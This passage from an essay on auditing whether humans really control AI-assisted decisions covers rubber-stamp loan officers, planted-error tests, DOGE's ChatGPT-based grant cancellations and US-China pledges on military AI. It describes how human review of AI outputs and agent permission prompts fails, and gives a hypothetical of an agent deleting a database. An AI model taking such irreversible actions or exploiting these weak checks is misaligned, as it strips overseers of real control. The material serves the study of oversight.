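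That record would still not settle who controls the finished work. The user chose auto mode and can interrupt it, and a colleague may read all the code before the company uses it. If the agent spends a day writing a program, that colleague may be the one who decides whether it is used. These checks may make no difference when the agent deletes a database, because the deletion has already happened by the time anyone reviews it.

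### What a logged click shows

The traces of a decision are scattered over several places, and only some of those are data centres.

| Trace | Where an inspector would find it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, weights and outputs | Data centre | What the model recommended and how it got there |
| Follow-up questions and corrections | Data centre | That a person, or a program posing as one, responded to the output |
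| Time between an agent's request and the result | Data centre | The longest that anyone can have spent reviewing the request |
| Approvals by a second model | Data centre | That the action didn't wait for a person |
| Clicks, permission settings and opened documents | Office software or the user's computer | That someone approved, or that nobody opened the file |
| Payments and letters | The lender's ordinary systems | What finally happened |
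| Manuals, contracts and staffing records | Legal and personnel files | Who had the right to decide, and how much time they had |
| What the reviewer noticed and would otherwise have done | Often nowhere | Whether the review could have changed the act |

One could object that the line between the data centre and the office is arbitrary. The "accept" button is software too, so a full record of computation would include every click and every document an officer opened. This is a good objection to how the thesis draws its boundary, because an inspector could see from the lender's software logs that branch B's officer never opened a file.

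But adding those logs means inspecting loan software, which usually runs on ordinary office servers that the proposals for monitoring AI chips don't cover. Inspectors would have to examine how individual employees work, which would raise problems of privacy and, in a defence ministry, secrecy. States might accept a sealed box that records fingerprints of network traffic and still refuse to hand over a log of what their officials read.

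The larger record can also fail in the way the smaller one did. Suppose branch B's officer hears about the inspection and starts keeping each tax return open for 40 seconds, without reading it, before clicking "accept". Another officer opens the same returns for 40 seconds, reads them and agrees with the model each time. Both leave identical records of clicks, times and documents. Only the second officer would have stopped at a return that contradicted the recommendation, but if no such return came up that week, the logs can't show this difference.

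A logged click shows that someone with access to the account approved the output, which helps decide whom to hold responsible. It is harder to log whether that person used judgement, because that depends partly on what they would have done with a different output.

Anthropic's August article describes an experiment in which a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The other 910 approved it, and their approvals would look normal in a log that recorded only the click.

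The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the article, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

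The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier does better than people. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

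Better records could even lead reviewers to approve actions with less scrutiny. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a verified record to each action an agent proposes, so that the reviewer can see which of the agent's claims a server has checked. It warns that the verified label may make reviewers more confident even when the facts behind the request are wrong. For high-risk actions, it recommends measuring how often reviewers approve something unsafe, as well as how much they trust the system.

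## What evidence could show who decides

To find out whether branch B's officer reads the files, an auditor has to study the officer. The auditor can check existing rotas, case notes and emails, and ask staff how they work. Changing what the officer sees and checking whether the decisions change usually gives better evidence, because the question is what the officer would have done with a different output.

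### Files and staff

Staffing records can show the most time reviewers could have spent on each case, as they did for Cigna's doctors. Performance targets can be just as informative. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the earnings welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because internal targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. An auditor who found such a target would have good reason to doubt the reviews even before examining individual cases.

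Case notes are easier to fake. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, asked for records made at the time that show what the human decision-maker actually considered. *Making review rights usable* (Contestability, 2026) explains that Thornhill's comment separates the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. For example, "Low income in March" might explain why the model recommended refusal, while "The bank statements show that March was typical" would explain why the officer agreed.

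But once officers know that auditors read the notes, they have a reason to write better notes without reviewing the files any better. A language model with access to the files can produce 1,000 different and specific notes in minutes. An auditor could instead look for facts that came from outside the file, such as from a phone call to the applicant's employer, and then call the employer to check.

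Interviews can uncover unwritten instructions. In the Polish job centres, where counsellors rarely changed a profile, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, according to EDPS. The computer's log couldn't have shown this pressure. But staff may describe the official procedure instead of what they do, especially if they think their manager will hear their answers. Asking about particular cases helps, such as why the officer refused one plumber and approved another. An officer who weighed both applications last week can probably explain, but even a careful one may have forgotten after a year.

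Whistleblowers supplied much of the public evidence about Cigna and Israel's Lavender system. They can reveal what an organisation would never show an auditor, but the absence of a whistleblower proves little. Branch B's officer may see nothing to report, because clicking "accept" has become the normal way to do the job.

### The cancelled humanities grants

If a court can demand correspondence and testimony, they can settle who made a decision. In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an agency that funds research, museums and documentaries. By law, the agency's chair has authority over its grants, and the termination letters carried the name of the acting chair, Michael McDonald. But the Authors Guild and other plaintiffs argued that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's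 cost-cutting body, had made the decisions.

Justin Fox of DOGE had entered descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT returned a yes or no with a short reason. It returned yes for a whaling museum that wanted to make an "inclusive" exhibition, and for a project to digitise old recordings of Boston Pops concerts. Fox and a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, combined the answers with ratings by the NEH's own staff to make a list of grants to cancel.

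In May, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled without a trial that DOGE had made the decisions and had no legal authority to do so. McDonald had testified that he "was the final decider", but the documents contradicted him. Days before the cancellations, Fox told McDonald that DOGE would carry them out that week and would "prefer that you remain on our side". Fox also drafted the termination letters and sent them under McDonald's name, which Judge Colleen McMahon called a "fig leaf". McDonald wrote to DOGE's staff that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". When lawyers asked him why certain grants had survived, he couldn't say.

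The disagreements between McDonald and DOGE were especially useful evidence of whose opinion counted. McDonald recommended keeping some grants, and Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. If they had agreed about every grant, their messages might not have shown who decided. The government had also told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory", and overruling the decision-maker plainly exceeds that authority.

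ChatGPT's own influence is less clear. The government argued that any discrimination in the classifications came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

Agreeing with ChatGPT doesn't by itself prove that DOGE's staff deferred to it. But some of its reasons were so weak that anyone checking them would probably have stopped, so the whaling museum's grant is an unplanned test of whether they deferred. However, the staff also selected grants because the Biden administration had awarded them, and they added some that NEH staff had marked "N/A". If they would have cancelled the museum's grant even if ChatGPT had answered "no", ChatGPT supplied a reason for the decision but didn't determine it.

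ChatGPT's logs would contain Fox's questions and the answers, but not his messages to McDonald. The plaintiffs got those messages only after a long dispute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government at first produced fewer than 30 documents from the NEH. In December 2025 the court ordered it to provide more, and it handed over about 3,700 the following month. The government appealed the ruling in July 2026, so a higher court may still disagree. Officials who have read about the case may put less in writing next time.

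### A verdict before the recommendation

The lender could hide the model's recommendation until the officer has entered a provisional verdict. Suppose the verdict differs from the recommendation in 60 of 1,000 files, and the officer then adopts the recommendation in 45 of them. The auditor has a list of 45 decisions that changed after the officer saw the output.

An officer who doesn't read the files will find this hard to fake. If the officer enters "approve" every time, 300 of the verdicts will differ from the model's, and the officer will have to switch all of them to match. But switching isn't always deference, because the model's output may reflect a debt that the officer missed. The lender could ask for a reason for each switch.

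This method misses any influence the AI system had before the provisional verdict. An officer might have formed that verdict from the system's summary of the file. A hiring manager who reads 40 applications before seeing their scores can't tell the auditor anything about the 360 that a filter had already removed.

The procedure also changes the reviews it is meant to measure. EDPS notes that some clinicians record their own judgement before seeing an AI recommendation because this can reduce automation bias and make them think harder about the case. That is a good reason to adopt the practice permanently, but a lender that tries it for one month can't assume that its officers are equally independent in the other eleven. Using it for every file also uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

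A second reviewer can provide a similar comparison. The EDPS distinguishes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", under which two people check a decision. They can work one after the other, or separately without knowing each other's verdict. An auditor learns more from separate reviews, provided the second reviewer doesn't see the model's recommendation either. A reviewer who sees a colleague's approval may approve the decision too without checking it.

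### Recommendations withheld at random

The lender could also withhold the recommendation altogether for randomly chosen files, as researchers did with the judge in the bail experiment. The model still produces a recommendation for each of these files, but only the auditor sees it. Suppose officers agree with the model on 98% of files when they see its recommendation and on 80% when they don't. Then

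98% − 80% = 18%,

so seeing the recommendation moved at least 18 in every 100 decisions towards the model. At branch A, the two figures would be almost the same.

Comparing refusal rates instead could hide the effect. If the model's recommendations turn 90 approvals into refusals and 90 refusals into approvals, the refusal rate stays the same even though 180 decisions have changed.

Withholding AI outputs from some reviewers shows how much the outputs influence decisions, but not whether reviewers can tell good outputs from bad. Researchers at the EU's Joint Research Centre tested both in recruitment and lending experiments with 1,400 professionals. According to the EDPS, some participants received AI recommendations and others didn't, and the recommendations came either from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that wasn't. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations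 than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests above fairness, so a reviewer who rejects an AI recommendation isn't necessarily protecting the applicant.

An officer notices when the recommendation is missing. At branch B, the officer would have nothing to accept and would have to open the file. The auditor would therefore learn what the officer can do but not what the officer usually does. It would also be useful to learn if nobody at the branch could decide the case.

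Some organisations can't reasonably run this test. A police force that believes its risk scores protect women from violence would need a very good reason to hide them from its officers.

### Planted errors

Reviewers could be tested with deliberate errors, as airport baggage screeners are. *Threat image projection* inserts realistic but fictional threats into the screeners' X-ray images. EDPS explains that these threats appear at unpredictable moments and that screeners learn immediately whether they caught one. A miss does no harm because no passenger is carrying the item.

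The lender could put false recommendations on 20 of the week's 1,000 files, which would measure dependence almost directly. If branch B's officer rejects 2% of recommendations at random, the chance of catching three or more of the 20 is under 1%, so an officer who catches 15 must be checking something.

The test is less precise for an officer in between. One who catches 10 of 20 might have a long-run detection rate from about 27% to 73%. If the officer catches 100 of 200, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%.

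An officer could catch every planted error by rejecting every recommendation, so the auditor also has to measure how often the officer rejects sound ones. Subtracting that rate from the detection rate gives a fairer score. Branch B rejects recommendations at random, so its score is 2% − 2%, or zero.

Detection rates in the experiments described earlier were low. Software testers rejected 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and puzzle-solvers rejected 20% of a chatbot's wrong answers, or 42% when they received payment and immediate feedback.

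The puzzle-solvers' improvement suggests that planted errors may also change reviewers' behaviour, since threat image projection gives immediate feedback too. EDPS recommends planting errors mainly for this reason, because people who rarely see an error become less vigilant. But this benefit makes the results harder to interpret, because an office that plants errors only during an inspection will probably look better that week than during the rest of the year.

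Planted errors also show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. Unlike a fictional gun in an X-ray image, a false refusal can hurt somebody, so the lender would have to stop the letter before it went out or use invented applicants.

### Why a single target fails

Suppose a regulator requires officers to override at least 5% of recommendations. Branch B's officer, who never reads the files, can comply by overriding 50 recommendations at random. Branch A's officer has found all 20 of the model's mistakes and now has to override 30 sound recommendations as well. The rule makes both branches' decisions worse, and it is easier to meet without reading the files.

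Other targets have the same weakness if reviewers can meet them with less effort than reviewing takes. An officer can meet a minimum time per file by leaving the file open during lunch, and a minimum length for notes by asking a language model to write them. Even a target for catching planted errors fails if a manager tells staff what to look for.

An auditor can make faking harder by combining measures. An officer who has to catch varied, unannounced errors while rejecting few sound recommendations will probably find it easiest to read the files. Somebody outside the office should choose the errors and change them regularly. EDPS also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to rotate the people who supervise such systems, so that they don't come to share the interests of the organisation they are checking. These measures still require judgement, because a high score on last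 month's errors may be a poor guide to how well an officer will catch the different errors a new model makes.

### What the United States and China have agreed

These methods work only if the auditor can get into the office. The same question about who decides comes up in agreements between states, but there the auditor usually doesn't have that access.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. A US memo had already prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures, so the main change was China's public commitment.

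Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argued that the commitment had shown that major powers could agree on this subject. It suggested that Trump and Xi reaffirm the commitment and discuss how AI could escalate a conflict, including what to do about AI errors. After their summit in May 2026, China announced talks with the United States on AI but gave no date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had issued no similar statement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

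A broader understanding followed in November 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He used the abbreviation "SI", for "super intelligence", which the White House says the leaders had agreed to use in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

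*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this means that the AI system makes the decision and a person takes part in some unspecified way. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so his grammar shouldn't be given too much weight. But a treaty that required only human involvement would permit an arrangement like branch B's.

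He also said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", without defining "major". The definition matters for AI systems that recommend targets, which the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons doesn't cover. An officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each recommendation from Lavender, the Israeli military's system, was involved in every strike, though the military disputes that account. A single air strike on a house may not count as a major action, but 1,000 such strikes surely would. The states would have to decide whether their rule applies to each strike or to the whole list of targets.

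### What an inspector would need to see

Suppose a state's early-warning software estimates a 90% chance that missiles are approaching and recommends a nuclear launch. An inspector could confirm the estimate and the recommendation by replaying the computation, but to find out who would decide, the inspector would need to know who receives the recommendation, whether they can see the radar data behind it, and how many minutes they have. The inspector would also want to know what has happened to officers who rejected a warning during an exercise.

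The best evidence would come from planting a false alarm in an exercise and seeing whether anyone stopped the launch. States have a strong reason to keep such results secret, because a rival who learned which false signals fooled the officers would know how to deceive them in a real crisis. Even the time allowed for a decision is sensitive, since an attacker could use it to work out how fast a first strike would have to be.

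A state might also benefit from leaving its rivals unsure who decides. They have less reason to attack if they believe that retaliation is almost automatic, and proof that a careful person might hesitate could look like a weakness. But this uncertainty also makes an accidental war more likely.

Nuclear launch decisions are so rare that an inspector can't calculate an override rate or take a random sample. Exercises are the only substitute, but officers may behave differently when they believe the missiles are real.

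An inspector studying target recommendations might have thousands of cases to examine. A state could disclose how many targets its staff approved and how many hours they worked, and the inspector could calculate the maximum average time per target. But the inspector would have to trust the state's totals, and a state at war would not want to reveal the pace of its operations. To judge the quality of the reviews, the inspector would also need the intelligence behind each target, which could expose informants and surveillance methods.

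### Three responses for an agreement

States could agree to inspect human practice despite these difficulties. The best argument for inspection is that it examines a person's ability to stop a bad recommendation, which the agreement is meant to protect. Even partial inspection can be useful. Two states could watch each other's officers handle invented data, interview retired staff, or run their own planted-error tests and share only the overall detection rates.

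Each of these compromises gives up some reliability. A state could send its best officers to the exercise, prepare the retired staff or invent the detection rates. The burden would also be uneven because a country with a free press and legal protection for whistleblowers would reveal more about itself than one without them. Full inspection would avoid some of these problems, but states have the most reason to refuse it.

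Another approach is to require a human act before any output takes effect. For example, the launch system might do nothing until two officers each turn a key. Inspectors could check this more easily because they could examine the equipment and watch a demonstration without learning how the officers think. The rule would prohibit systems that launch unless somebody objects in time. It would also slow down a malfunction and leave an identifiable person responsible.

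The officers could still turn their keys whenever the software told them to. If each officer had the same 13.6% chance of catching a bad output as the software testers, and their judgements were independent, at least one would catch it about 25% of the time. Two officers looking at the same screen are unlikely to be independent, so the second officer would help less than that. This is better than no chance of stopping a launch, but far from what most people would call human control. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody added a way around the keys after they left.

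A required click would probably achieve less for target recommendations. Officers who approve hundreds of targets a week can start clicking out of habit, and a government could use the record of their approvals to show that it had complied.

The remaining approach is to presume that the AI system decides unless its user shows otherwise. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations whose reviewers rely heavily on automated recommendations treat the system as if it were operating alone and apply safeguards accordingly. Colorado's law presumes something comparable about firms. Under a treaty with this presumption, a state that used AI to recommend launches or targets would have to produce evidence that people made the decisions.

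This has the advantage of putting the burden on the state that has the evidence. That state could choose what to reveal, but it wouldn't benefit from revealing nothing. Military planners often have to prepare for the worst from a rival anyway, so the presumption would partly write existing practice into the agreement.

But a presumption works best when somebody can test the evidence offered against it. In the humanities case, a judge could order the government to hand over thousands of documents, and lawyers could question McDonald under oath. No court has that power over a nuclear state's launch procedures. A careful state that kept its evidence secret would look the same as a careless one, and a state that staged convincing exercises might look more careful than either.

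If failing to rebut the presumption counted as breaking the treaty, states would have to choose between exposing secrets, giving up useful software and hiding that they used it. Many would refuse to sign. A milder rule could require a state that hadn't rebutted the presumption to give warning of major software changes and answer questions through the new channel for AI incidents. States might accept this rule, but it wouldn't stop them from letting an AI system decide.

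For nuclear weapons, requiring a human act before launch seems the best place to start, because inspectors can check for it and it rules out a launch no person has approved. An agreement could add a presumption that the officers are only approving the software's decision unless the state shows that they can see the radar data themselves. The state could show this using invented data in an empty control room, without revealing how its officers perform. Inspectors would then know that the officers had the means to question a false alarm, but not whether they would do so.
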